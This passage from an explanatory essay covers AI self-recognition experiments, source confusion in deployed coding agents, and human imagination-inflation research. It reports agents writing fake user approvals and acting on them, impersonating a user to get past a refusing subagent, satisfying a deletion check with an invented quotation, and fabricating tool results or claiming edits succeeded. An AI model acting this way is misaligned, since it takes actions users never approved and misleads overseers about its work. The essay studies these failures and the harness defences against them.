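None of the six models behaved much like the average. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated each model's d′, the signal-detection measure of how well it separates the two sources. A d′ of 0 means the model can't separate them, while an unbiased judge with a d′ of 2 would get 84% right. Without feedback, most of the models were near 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

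If one model had source memory for 70% of the words and the other five had none, the average would be about 12%, close to the estimated 15%. So one model may account for most of the average source memory. The bias also varied. In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, a version of Gemma 3 27B answered "external" for every word it had generated.

Feedback also affected the models differently. After 10 pairs, d′ rose to 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B but fell to −0.95 for Gemma 3 12B, so the smaller model was now wrong more often than right. Across the delayed tests, the models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

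### Lost information, a misread question or a habit of answering

According to psychscanner, the software sends the whole conversation each time, but Ollama, the program that ran the models, could still have dropped early pairs if its default context length was short. Ollama's *context length* lists defaults of about 4,000 tokens on computers with little graphics memory and 256,000 on those with the most. The researchers used a computing cluster, so a long context is plausible, but they don't report the length, and the defaults may have changed since. Conversations with feedback were the most likely to lose early pairs, because every message repeated several sentences about the previous answer.

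A habit of answering "external" is the simplest explanation for how the version of Gemma 3 27B answered. The psychscanner guide gives an even clearer example from a small model with 360 million parameters. In a demonstration with four words, two of which the model had generated, it answered "external" with the same confidence for all four, so it would have scored full marks on a test that used only supplied words.

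Gemma 3 12B's errors after feedback look more like a misunderstanding. A model can't be wrong much more often than chance unless its answers are related to the correct ones, so it may have distinguished the sources but swapped the labels. It could also have been repeating the last correct answer, since each feedback message gave the correct source of the previous word. If the test questions tended to alternate between own and supplied words, a model that did this would usually be wrong even if it couldn't distinguish the sources at all. The sample of real output in the psychscanner guide does start with an own word, a supplied one, an own one and a supplied one, but Ranjan and colleagues describe the order as random, and four alternating items could easily be chance.

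A plainer question would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask a model whether the user's message that began with a particular word contained a blank. If the model answered this correctly but got "internal or external" wrong, the information would still be available to it, and the problem would lie in how it understood or answered the original question.

Li and colleagues' results show that a model can have information about roles in its context but use it only when it reasons before answering. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had this information in both conditions. When it had to answer immediately, it claimed 15% of assistant messages and 14% of other messages as its own. After reasoning, it claimed 66% of assistant messages and 0% of other messages.

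### Stronger models and a different right answer

Results from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 are a poor guide to how the strongest models would do, and results varied widely between releases among three Qwen models of the same size. General ability doesn't guarantee recognition either, since in Li and colleagues' main test a model's recognition was unrelated to its score on graduate-level science questions.

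In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which its preference was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the assistant's turn. After the model replied, they asked it whether all the assistant text was its own.

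The correct answer about inserted assistant text is "not me" in this test, whereas the answer that counts as recognition in Li and colleagues' test is "you". A model that tracks who really generated a text would therefore do well on this test and badly on theirs, and neither result alone shows whether it can monitor sources.

Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text it had produced in the conversation. The insertions were hard to detect because, in the basic version of the test, the model had written them itself in a separate conversation. Detection also depended on how the question was worded, and with the most helpful prompting Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. But warning models about insertions in advance also made them more likely to deny writing their own text, so some of the improvement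 from such prompts may come from a greater tendency to deny authorship in general.

Biases also appear in stronger models. Wang and colleagues showed several models transcripts of software repairs, including some the models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful repairs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a repair if it had worked, which suggests they were partly judging who deserved credit. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own repairs from other models' fairly well, but it mentioned hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages. Removing the tags changed its answers substantially.

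Most users never ask an assistant which of its earlier messages it actually wrote. When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant turn in a conversation and just asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 objected, and only rarely.

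## Can a model recognise its own writing when nothing marks it?

When a paragraph that an assistant wrote last week comes back inside a tool result, nothing marks it as the assistant's. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some Claude models can consult their earlier internal states to detect words that someone else placed in their turn, but those states are gone once the conversation is over, so the assistant has only the words themselves as evidence.

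According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), separate classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, but researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own writing.

Researchers test self-recognition in three ways. In a pairwise test, a model sees two texts and chooses the one it wrote. In a yes-or-no test, it sees one text and says whether it is the author. In a naming test, it picks the author from a list. A model can do well or badly on any of these tests for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as favouring the first text, always answering "no", or picking one name more often than the others.

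### Ten models and a favourite answer

Two early studies reached opposite conclusions. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own summaries from those written by people. That year, Davidson and colleagues gave models security questions, each with a set of answers that included the model's own. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that Davidson's team found no consistent self-recognition in any model. The models tended to choose whichever answer they judged best.

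*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model judged all the texts.

On the yes-or-no test, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, because it had written only a tenth of the texts. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, and none exceeded 90%. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it was unwise to claim authorship without being certain, which is a reason to answer "no" regardless of the text.

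A model that scores below 90% may still have some ability to recognise its own writing. A model that labelled 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's as its own would score only 76%, although it could partly tell them apart.

The results of the naming test are harder to attribute to a model's preference for certain names, because guessing gives a score of 10% whichever names it prefers. A model that always recognised its own texts and guessed about the rest would score about 20%. The ten models averaged between 10% and 11%.

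GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts, but the models tested named them as the author in 94% of answers for short texts and 98% for long ones. Only five models ever named themselves for short texts, and only four did for long ones. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, regardless of which model had written the text.

The reasoning of four models suggests why. They often treated GPT, Claude and Gemini as the leading models and associated good writing with them, much as people who can't remember who said something attribute it to the person it suits. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written the text and used that phrase more than any other model.

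### Choosing the better text

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier studies disagree largely because they asked the question differently. They tested 21 models on replies to 250 requests, including summaries, conversation, safety questions and programming tasks. The models saw each request along with the replies.

A model's success depended heavily on whose text it had to reject. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Models came close to a perfect score against much weaker writers and fell below chance against stronger ones, as they would if they claimed whichever text seemed better. When the researchers asked which reply was better instead, the pairwise results correlated closely with those from the recognition test.

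Quality didn't explain everything, however. The researchers estimated how accurate each model would be against a writer with the same Arena rating, and the table shows some of these estimates for texts in a user message. Chance is 50% in both columns because the yes-or-no score weights a model's own texts and other models' texts equally.

| Model | Pairwise | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
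| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

When models with and without reasoning are counted separately, 21 of 23 estimates for the pairwise test were above 50%, 17 of them clearly. Most models did worse on the yes-or-no test, where they had no second text for comparison. Putting the texts in assistant turns didn't generally help, since every text then had the same role marker.

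These estimates are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Equal Arena ratings mean that people like two models' replies about equally, but a model may still prefer its own, because the same tendencies may affect both how it writes and how it judges writing. It would then choose its own text as the better one without recognising it. A stricter test would pair texts that the model itself rates equally.

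Training can improve a model's recognition of its own writing, but it can also teach the model to treat another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. When gpt-oss-20b later ranked several models' replies, it placed Qwen's 1.14 places higher on average than it had before the training.

Some tests of self-recognition don't require a model to identify which style is its own. In one *AwarenessBench* task (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model is given one text it wrote and one a person wrote, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", and then matches two new texts to the same entities. It can do this just by comparing the styles of the new texts with those of the first two.

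### Entropy and surprise

A model might also respond differently to its own writing without being able to identify it as its own. Researchers can look for this difference in its next-token predictions. For example, two models might both be given the words "leave them as they" and assign probabilities to three possible next words.

| Next word | Probability in model A | Surprise in model A | Probability in model B | Surprise in model B |
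|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| stand | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| were | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The surprise of a word is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the next word turns out to be "stand", model A is more surprised than model B. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is before it sees the word:

H = −Σ p ln p.

This is the average surprise the model should expect. It is 0.39 for model A and 1.09 for model B, in units called nats.

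Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read its own answers and the others'. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. If the cause were that one model wrote more predictable text, all five would have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers.

Llama 3.1 70B showed this advantage whether the answers were in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any chat template, so it didn't need a role marker to respond differently to its own text. Assistant formatting lowered entropy further and made the advantage larger.

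The advantage models showed for their own text also grew with model size. It was almost zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. The researchers note that even their largest models were well behind the leading ones.

To see when the effect develops, they compared four versions of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training:

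| Training so far | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| General text only | Little difference |
| Plus example replies | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Plus choices between better and worse replies | Lower in all three formats |
| Plus reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower still in all three formats |

The two middle stages use replies collected beforehand, so a model apparently doesn't need to train on its own fresh output to develop the effect. But the evidence comes from one model family, and the researchers say they don't fully understand how the effect arises.

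Surprise probably explains part of it. G. and Lindsey gave Llama a fixed context, added one token, and measured its entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

When a token was more surprising than expected, the model became less certain about the next one. Outside the chat format, a token that was exactly as surprising as expected left the model's entropy about the same (β was close to zero). In the chat format, such a token lowered entropy (β was strongly negative). Changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, which suggests that surprise affects entropy and doesn't just correlate with it.

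Other authors' texts contain more words that the model wouldn't have chosen, and each one can make it less certain about what follows. This could produce much of the entropy difference even if the model doesn't represent who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but "sensitivity to familiar writing" might be more accurate. They also found that Llama relied on a different mechanism when it reported that words had been placed in its turn.

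### A pirate's summary

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* separates a model's authorship from its usual voice. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It was then asked who wrote the summaries, both as the ordinary assistant and in each persona, and the experiment recorded the probability that it would answer "Me".

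As an ordinary assistant, the model gave a probability of about 0.85 that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero for human ones. It gave 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. When it was in a persona, it gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.78. It seems to have judged whether a text fitted its current voice rather than whether it had generated the text.

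The more uncertain the ordinary assistant was when reading a persona's text (as measured by entropy), compared with the model in that persona, the less likely it was to claim the text as its own. Across the 22 personas, the correlation was −0.81.

This simple rule failed when the model judged in a distinctive persona. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with probability 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30. A persona's entropy on a text predicted these answers best when compared with the ordinary assistant's entropy on the same text. The pirate, for example, was more likely to claim a text that was more predictable to it than to the assistant. For seven of eight distinctive personas, the assistant was among the three best baselines for this comparison.

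Changing the model's internal activations along a direction associated with entropy also changed its answers. At one extreme, it claimed both its own summaries and human ones with a probability of about 0.99, and at the other, the probability was about 0.05 for both. A change in guessing bias would produce this pattern. The experiment shows that the direction can influence whether the model answers "Me", but not that the model uses it to tell its own text from anyone else's.

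### Is recognition just familiarity?

People sometimes judge where something came from by how familiar it feels. A songwriter who has forgotten hearing a tune may think they composed it because it comes to mind easily, but in the "it had to be you" effect, people attribute what feels familiar to someone else. Familiarity therefore doesn't identify a source without an assumption about why the thing is familiar.

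A text may be unsurprising to a model because it resembles what the model would write, or because the model saw it many times in training, so low surprise doesn't establish that the model wrote it. A tune usually feels familiar to a person because they have heard it before, whereas a model has no memory of the paragraph it wrote last week. That paragraph is predictable to the model because it would probably write something similar again.

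Llama assigned almost no probability to having written well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy when reading them was very low. This is strong evidence against the simplest familiarity theory, that a model attributes any predictable text to itself.

A better version of the theory compares two explanations of the text:

P(own | text) / P(other | text) = [P(text | own) / P(text | other)] × [P(own) / P(other)].

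The last fraction compares the probabilities the model assigned to each author before reading the text. The first fraction on the right depends on how predictable the text is for the model and for other writers. If a sentence has a total surprise of 30 nats for the model and 34 for another writer, the evidence favours the model as author by e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If a famous sentence has a surprise of 5 nats for both, the evidence favours neither. A model that made this comparison could conclude that it didn't write a famous text, however predictable the text was, if it had initially assigned a higher probability to another author.

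The persona results fit this theory when the ordinary assistant serves as the other writer, but it is less clear what the ordinary assistant uses for comparison. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tried the base model, trained on general text but not yet as an assistant, for this role and found that it did not work well. So the theory is incomplete in the case that matters most for deployed assistants.

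Another problem is that surprise depends on what the model knows about the request. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise news articles in one or two sentences and compared these summaries with human ones. The table compares average surprise with a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. It shows how often each method would rank a random model summary as more likely to be the model's than a random human one, where 50% is chance.

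| Model | Surprise, with the request | Surprise, without it | Classifier, without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 32.3% | 99.99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 47.9% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1% | 52.3% | 98.6% |

Without the request that produced a text, low surprise was no better than chance as a sign that the model had written it, and for Ministral, low surprise was more often a sign of someone else's writing. An assistant checking a draft usually won't have the request that produced an old paragraph, so low surprise alone may be a poor guide to whether it wrote the paragraph.

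The classifier shows that the activations contain other information, but not that the models use it. It only had to distinguish a model's summaries from human ones, so it may have learned what AI writing looks like in general and could mistake another model's paragraph for the model's own.

Research on AI judges also suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Models often rate their own output too highly, and one theory is that they prefer text they find unsurprising. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the output each judge found least surprising. The judges still favoured their own work on a programming benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no favouritism. On a medical benchmark the ratio was 1.03. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored the same text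 differently depending on who they were told had written it. This shows that beliefs about authorship affect judges, but not how a judge forms such a belief when there is no label.

To separate these explanations, researchers could match a model's own texts with other models' texts that are equally predictable to it and that it rates equally good. If the model then did no better than chance at picking out its own, predictability and quality would be enough to explain its earlier success. If it still succeeded, researchers could also match the texts on how much more predictable they are to this model than to other models. If it succeeded even then, it would be using something else, perhaps knowledge of its own style.

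A second model could take the same test after seeing labelled examples of the first model's writing. If it did equally well, a model would need only information about a particular writer's style and about which writer it is to recognise its own writing, not special access to its own workings.

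## What do confusions of source look like in deployed AI systems?

Users rarely ask a deployed assistant which words are its own, so they usually discover its confusion about sources when it acts on that confusion. The evidence is case reports, mostly from programmers who use Claude Code or similar agents, which don't show how often these errors occur. Dwyer suggests that people may notice only when the assistant gives itself permission to do something bad, in which case many milder errors go unreported.

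### The model's own words taken for the user's

Dwyer first noticed the problem on 27 January 2026. Dwyer had been running Claude Code for months with its permission prompts switched off, and had taught it how to publish several websites. So after Claude told itself to leave the five typos in the draft, it published the draft without needing approval. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just given itself that instruction, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the typos and published the draft again.

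In the second case, Claude had been looking for cheap flights and hadn't covered every route. It asked whether to search again for the missing ones, then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying the existing results were enough. The answer also said "I" would check the Paris route by hand, a plan Dwyer had never mentioned.

In April, Dwyer added two cases from other people. A Reddit user showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is an expensive AI processor) and then attributing the order to the user. A programmer called nathell shared a transcript in which Claude wrote "Shall I commit this progress?" (save the changes to the project's history) and then treated its own reply as the user's approval.

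The same month, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reported the error in unattended sessions where Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop. Between checks, it wrote a message headed "Human:" and acted on it, sometimes changing how it monitored the runs. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A commenter described a similar case from March. Claude had asked whether to commit its work, and a notice appeared that a background agent had finished. Claude then wrote "Yes, please commit" and added an instruction to change a default setting. The commenter interrupted and said they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed and dropped it. Dwyer had got the opposite answer, but by asking a question rather than making a statement Claude could accept. A model's response when challenged is poor evidence of what it took the words to be when it acted.

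Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes further cases from the company's internal use. In one, Claude was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

Another case looks more like forgery than confusion. A subagent, a second agent working for Claude, refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Claude then started a new subagent with a message that began "I am", followed by the user's name, and said the user had written the review. The user had typed only "post". Claude had reasoned beforehand that an instruction delivered this way might count as the user's, so it apparently knew the words were its own. A safeguard blocked the command.

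In a third case, which is harder to classify, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Claude satisfied the check with a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic puts the subagent and deletion cases in a broader category, working around safety checks, which it found in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so that figure isn't a rate for source errors.

### Tool results taken for the user's words

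A user of a search company's assistant complained that Claude 3.7 kept treating web results as if the user had supplied them. The assistant had done the searching itself, but its later replies described the user as "showing" it the information. It also responded as though the user were uploading the same files with every new message.

Some harnesses put tool results in user messages, which may encourage this mistake. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 17,305 events with the user role in 88 Claude Code threads. A person couldn't plausibly have typed 86.7% of them, because they were tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted. A model that learned to treat everything in the user role as the user's own words would usually be wrong in threads like these.

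### Supplied text taken for the model's own

Nobody seems to have documented a clear case of source confusion in a deployed product. One user noticed that recent Claude models, deep in a long conversation, wrote "We find" without quotation marks while summarising a paper, as if they had written it. That could be an internalizing error or just careless paraphrase.

Agents readily adopt other people's ideas. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, added a plausible but wrong suggestion, worded as the user's opinion, to each task in six benchmarks. Scores fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a set of command-line tasks dropped from 67.4% to 36.0%. But an agent can follow a bad suggestion while correctly attributing it to the user, and the scores don't distinguish this from confusion about the source.

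The lack of reports is weak evidence that the error is rare. When an assistant presents the user's idea as its own conclusion, it seems only to be agreeing with the user, so the user is unlikely to report it.

### Claims about things that no tool returned

Sometimes the supposed source doesn't exist. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives a user's account of asking GitHub's Copilot agent to create a file and replace a repeated paragraph in three others. The agent said it had succeeded, but the new file was empty and the other three were unchanged. It kept insisting that the edits had gone through.

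*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), whose author sells a handbook on the problem, summarises user reports that point to one trigger. When Claude Code runs several tools at once and one fails, it may cancel the rest. Claude then sometimes makes up the missing results, and in one report it also made up an instruction from the user.

Claude can also claim to have seen something that wasn't there. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up* (therealjhuber) describes a case in which Claude reported finding a hidden malicious instruction and asked how to proceed. The user chose to investigate the instruction first, then asked whether it was real. Claude searched the files, found no trace of it and admitted it had made the instruction up.

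A model can make a false report without confusing its sources. Copilot's editing tool, for example, might have returned a success message without changing anything. In that case, the agent at first accurately reported what the tool returned, and its mistake was to trust that message over the user's objection.

Only this group has figures resembling rates, and they measure different things. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions, and inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the failures it classified, not 23% of sessions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes on a shared set of training tasks, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scores models on "input hallucination" in about 4,100 simulated investigations, and Mythos 5.1 did better than its predecessors. But that score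 combines invented files, tool outputs and user messages, so we can't tell from it which source a model gets wrong.

### Harness fault or model fault?

A message the user never sent has three main explanations. The harness may have put the wrong label on some text, the model may have written a user's turn, or the model may have misread correctly labeled text. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the model's raw output, the exact input of the next request, and a separate record of what the user typed or clicked.

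| Explanation | Raw output of the model | Input of the next request |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels text | The words are reasoning or ordinary assistant text, or aren't there at all | The words are in a user message |
| The model writes a user's turn | The words follow a user marker or a typed label such as "Human:" | The words are in either role, depending on whether the harness caught them |
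| The model misreads the record | The words are assistant text | The words are still assistant text, but the model treats them as the user's |

In all three cases, the record of typing and clicking contains no such message. The second and third explanations can also both apply, because a model may write what the user would probably say, then mistake its own line for the user's.

Dwyer blamed the harness because Claude was so confident that the message was Dwyer's. But a model that judges the source by style would be just as confident, since "Please deploy" sounds more like a user than like the internal reasoning that Dwyer thought the harness had mislabelled. Dwyer also later noted a pattern of errors near the limit of the context window. That pattern and the reports from other interfaces count against a single bug in Claude Code, although several harnesses could each have faults.

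At least one fault was plainly in the harness. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed an error that made Claude Code treat scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. Before the fix, such a message could approve a pending action in auto mode, in which Claude Code asks for permission less often. A model that relied on that approval would have read its record correctly.

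Other cases seem to involve both. In nathell's session and the commenter's, background work finished before the user had answered Claude's question. If the notice that the work was done arrived in the user role, Claude saw a new user turn with no reply in it, and may have written the reply it expected. Anthropic made a change in July that fits this account. Notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to stop Claude from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. The release note doesn't mention Dwyer's case, and Dwyer doesn't mention such a notice, though Dwyer did suspect that Claude's greater use of subagents was involved.

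*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026) describes a case in which an agent in the programming tool Cursor offered a user several options, and a message saying "I choose B" in Chinese then appeared, with a date and the tags that Cursor puts around user messages. The agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed that the program sometimes prompted the model to continue after it had finished, and that the model sometimes reproduced the tags in its own output. Together, the two bugs caused a loop of repeated requests that used up some of the customer's quota. Staff later said that the first bug had become much less common, but that they were still working on the second.

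Users can't easily diagnose this from outside. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that several changes to Claude Code, including an instruction to be less wordy, had together looked like a broad decline in quality. Anthropic didn't reproduce the problems at first in its own use and tests, and had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

### Why a false permission is worse than a false attribution

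If Claude had wrongly credited Dwyer with saying that a flight cost $875, either of them could have looked up the fare, which doesn't depend on who mentioned it. The instruction "Please deploy", however, is valid only if it came from someone entitled to give it. Claude could have checked every word of the draft and still not known whether it was allowed to publish.

When a system acts on permission the user never gave, it can also cause harm before anyone notices. Dwyer could correct the article within minutes, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover. Afterwards, the transcript may seem to show that the user agreed.

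A commenter on the "Human:" reports also worried that a model could invent a user who allows a shortcut, such as skipping a failing test, and so avoid having to choose between the shortcut and its instructions. This is speculation, though Anthropic's deletion case is similar in that the experiment Claude was running needed the computing power that the deletion would free.

Invented facts can also do damage. For example, therealjhuber made a decision about a security incident that hadn't happened. A search of the files was enough to show that the incident was invented.

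### Approvals that the model can't write

The most direct remedy is for the harness to record approvals itself. When the assistant calls the publishing tool, ordinary code would look for a click or typed reply from the user approving publication of this version of the draft. Without one, the tool wouldn't run, whatever the conversation contained. The check in Anthropic's deletion case failed because it accepted a quotation that the model supplied.

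In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind. Its decisions rely on the operator's rules and on approval events recorded by the program that runs the agent, and involve no language model. Permission for a delegated action covers exact parameters, expires, and allows a limited number of uses. The gate also tracks where data came from, which led to refusals in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

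A genuine approval can also go out of date. If the user approves a draft and the assistant then rewrites a paragraph, the approval no longer covers what the assistant is about to publish. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, therefore proposes checking, when an action takes effect, that a current approval covers exactly that action.

*ToolFence* (2026) labels each value in a proposed action by whether it appears word for word in the user's authenticated request, came from a tool, or came from the model. A language model then judges whether to allow the action, and refuses if uncertain. The labels would help expose an invented web address. They are less reliable as a test of consent, because a request not to publish a file, such as "don't publish draft.md", also contains the file's name word for word.

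Harness records also need protection. *Claude Code Bug Let Planning Tool Execute Destructive Code Changes Without Consent* describes a user's complaint that a planning tool returned an approval the user hadn't given. In November 2026, Anthropic stopped add-on scripts in some cloud sessions from replacing a user's answer, or the plan a tool returns, before Claude reads it (Anthropic, 2026). It also added a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt, which suits unattended sessions like the ones that produced the "Human:" messages.

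Many readers told Dwyer to give Claude less access, and Dwyer replied that this wasn't the point. Restricting access limits the damage but doesn't remove the confusion. An approval prompt would have helped Dwyer only if it had stayed on for publishing while the other prompts were off.

An approval record would not have revealed that Copilot's file was empty, since the user had asked for the edits. *ToolFence* notes that a recorded tool call doesn't certify that the operation succeeded, so the harness or the user has to check the file's contents.

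## Do imagined events and a model's own mistakes come to be taken as fact?

When Copilot kept claiming that its edits had gone through, its context already contained its first report that they had, and each later reply continued from that report. People can also come to believe something they produced themselves. After imagining an event that never happened, they may become more confident that it did, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation.

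### Imagining a broken window

In *Imagination inflation*, Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) gave people a list of 40 childhood events and asked how likely it was that each had happened to them. Two weeks later, different participants imagined different events from the list. One event was running towards a window, tripping, and breaking the glass with a hand. The participants then rated the whole list again. Of those who imagined the broken window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it.

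People can become more confident that an event happened without remembering it. The researchers counted a move from "definitely didn't happen" to "probably didn't" as a rise in confidence. They also had no record of anyone's childhood, so imagining the accident may have helped some people recall a real one.

In 1998 Goff and Roediger, in *Imagination inflation for action events*, avoided this problem by supplying the events. People heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some, imagined carrying out others, and only listened to the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions one, three or five times, including some that were not in the first session. In a third session, they had to pick out the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

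The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly claimed to have performed it in the first. This happened with actions they had only heard about, and even with actions that hadn't come up in the first session.

Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, used a similar procedure with 210 people. Some actions were ordinary, such as flipping a coin, and others were bizarre, such as sitting on dice. The final test came two weeks later, and repeated imagining again led to more errors. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes a version on a university campus. During a walk, one group performed some actions and imagined performing others, while a second group watched the experimenter perform actions or imagined the experimenter performing them. Two weeks later, both groups falsely recalled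 performances they had imagined only once.

### Is it only regression to the mean?

Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. If someone rates an event 2 on a scale of 1 to 8, part of the low rating may come from a passing doubt or a careless answer. On average,

second rating = m + r(x − m),

where x is the first rating, m is the average rating and r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With m = 4 and r = 0.8, events that people first rated 2 would average 2.4 the second time, although nobody had imagined anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

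In 2001 the psychologists Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued that regression toward the mean explained imagination inflation. They repeated the childhood experiment and found that low ratings rose and high ratings fell, whether or not people had imagined the events. Garry and four other psychologists replied that regression affects imagined and unimagined events alike, so it can't explain a larger rise for the imagined ones. In the broken-window result, the 12% for people who hadn't imagined the event already includes any effect of regression.

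The reply is right about the logic, though the difference in any single small experiment could still be due to chance. The experiments with actions are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on changes in an earlier rating, and because errors increased with the number of times people imagined the action.

In a 2003 experiment, Giuliana Mazzoni and Amina Memon also addressed the possibility that imagining brings back memories of real events. They used a medical procedure that British children had never undergone, in which a nurse takes a skin sample from the little finger. People who imagined it became more confident that it had happened to them, and reported more memories of it, than people who only read about it.

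In 2017 Alan Scoboria and his colleagues pooled and re-examined the reports of 423 people from eight studies that used stronger suggestions, each about a false childhood event. They judged that 30% of these people had formed a false memory. The rate was 46% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph. The separate effect of imagination is unclear because the exercise was combined with personal details and a researcher's assurance that the event was real.

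### A confused source or a misread feeling?

According to the source-monitoring framework, people infer that an event happened when their memory of it has perceptual detail and lacks traces of mental work. With repeated imagining, people may picture an action such as breaking a toothpick in more detail and with less effort, so the memory comes to resemble that of a real action. Goff and Roediger considered their results broadly consistent with this account. In the campus experiment, people also developed false memories after imagining someone else perform the action, so the effect can't depend on remembering imagined movements of one's own.

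The rival account relies on familiarity. Imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind later, and the person takes this ease as a sign that it happened. They can make this error just by overlooking why the event feels familiar, without mistaking a particular memory of imagining it for a memory of the event.

If familiarity explains the effect, other ways of making an event familiar should also make people more confident that it happened. In 2004 Stefanie Sharman, Maryanne Garry and Carl Beuke found that people who paraphrased descriptions of childhood events became more confident that the events had happened, much as people who imagined them did. This supports the familiarity explanation, but in Mazzoni and Memon's experiment imagining an event had a stronger effect than reading about it, which suggests that imagery adds something. Paraphrasing, however, takes more thought than reading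 and may lead people to picture the event anyway. The review *Imagination and Memory* found evidence for both source confusion and familiarity but did not settle which is the main mechanism.

The action experiments are somewhat better evidence for source confusion. Someone could believe that "break the toothpick" came up in the first session because it feels familiar, but that feeling doesn't indicate whether they performed the action or only heard about it. A supporter of the familiarity account would also have to assume that people expect the actions they performed to feel the most familiar.

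On either account, the person has lost or ignored the connection between the event and having imagined it. Someone who clearly remembers picturing the window at a researcher's request can explain both the image and its familiarity, so has no reason to become more confident that the event happened.

### How a model comes to defend a wrong answer

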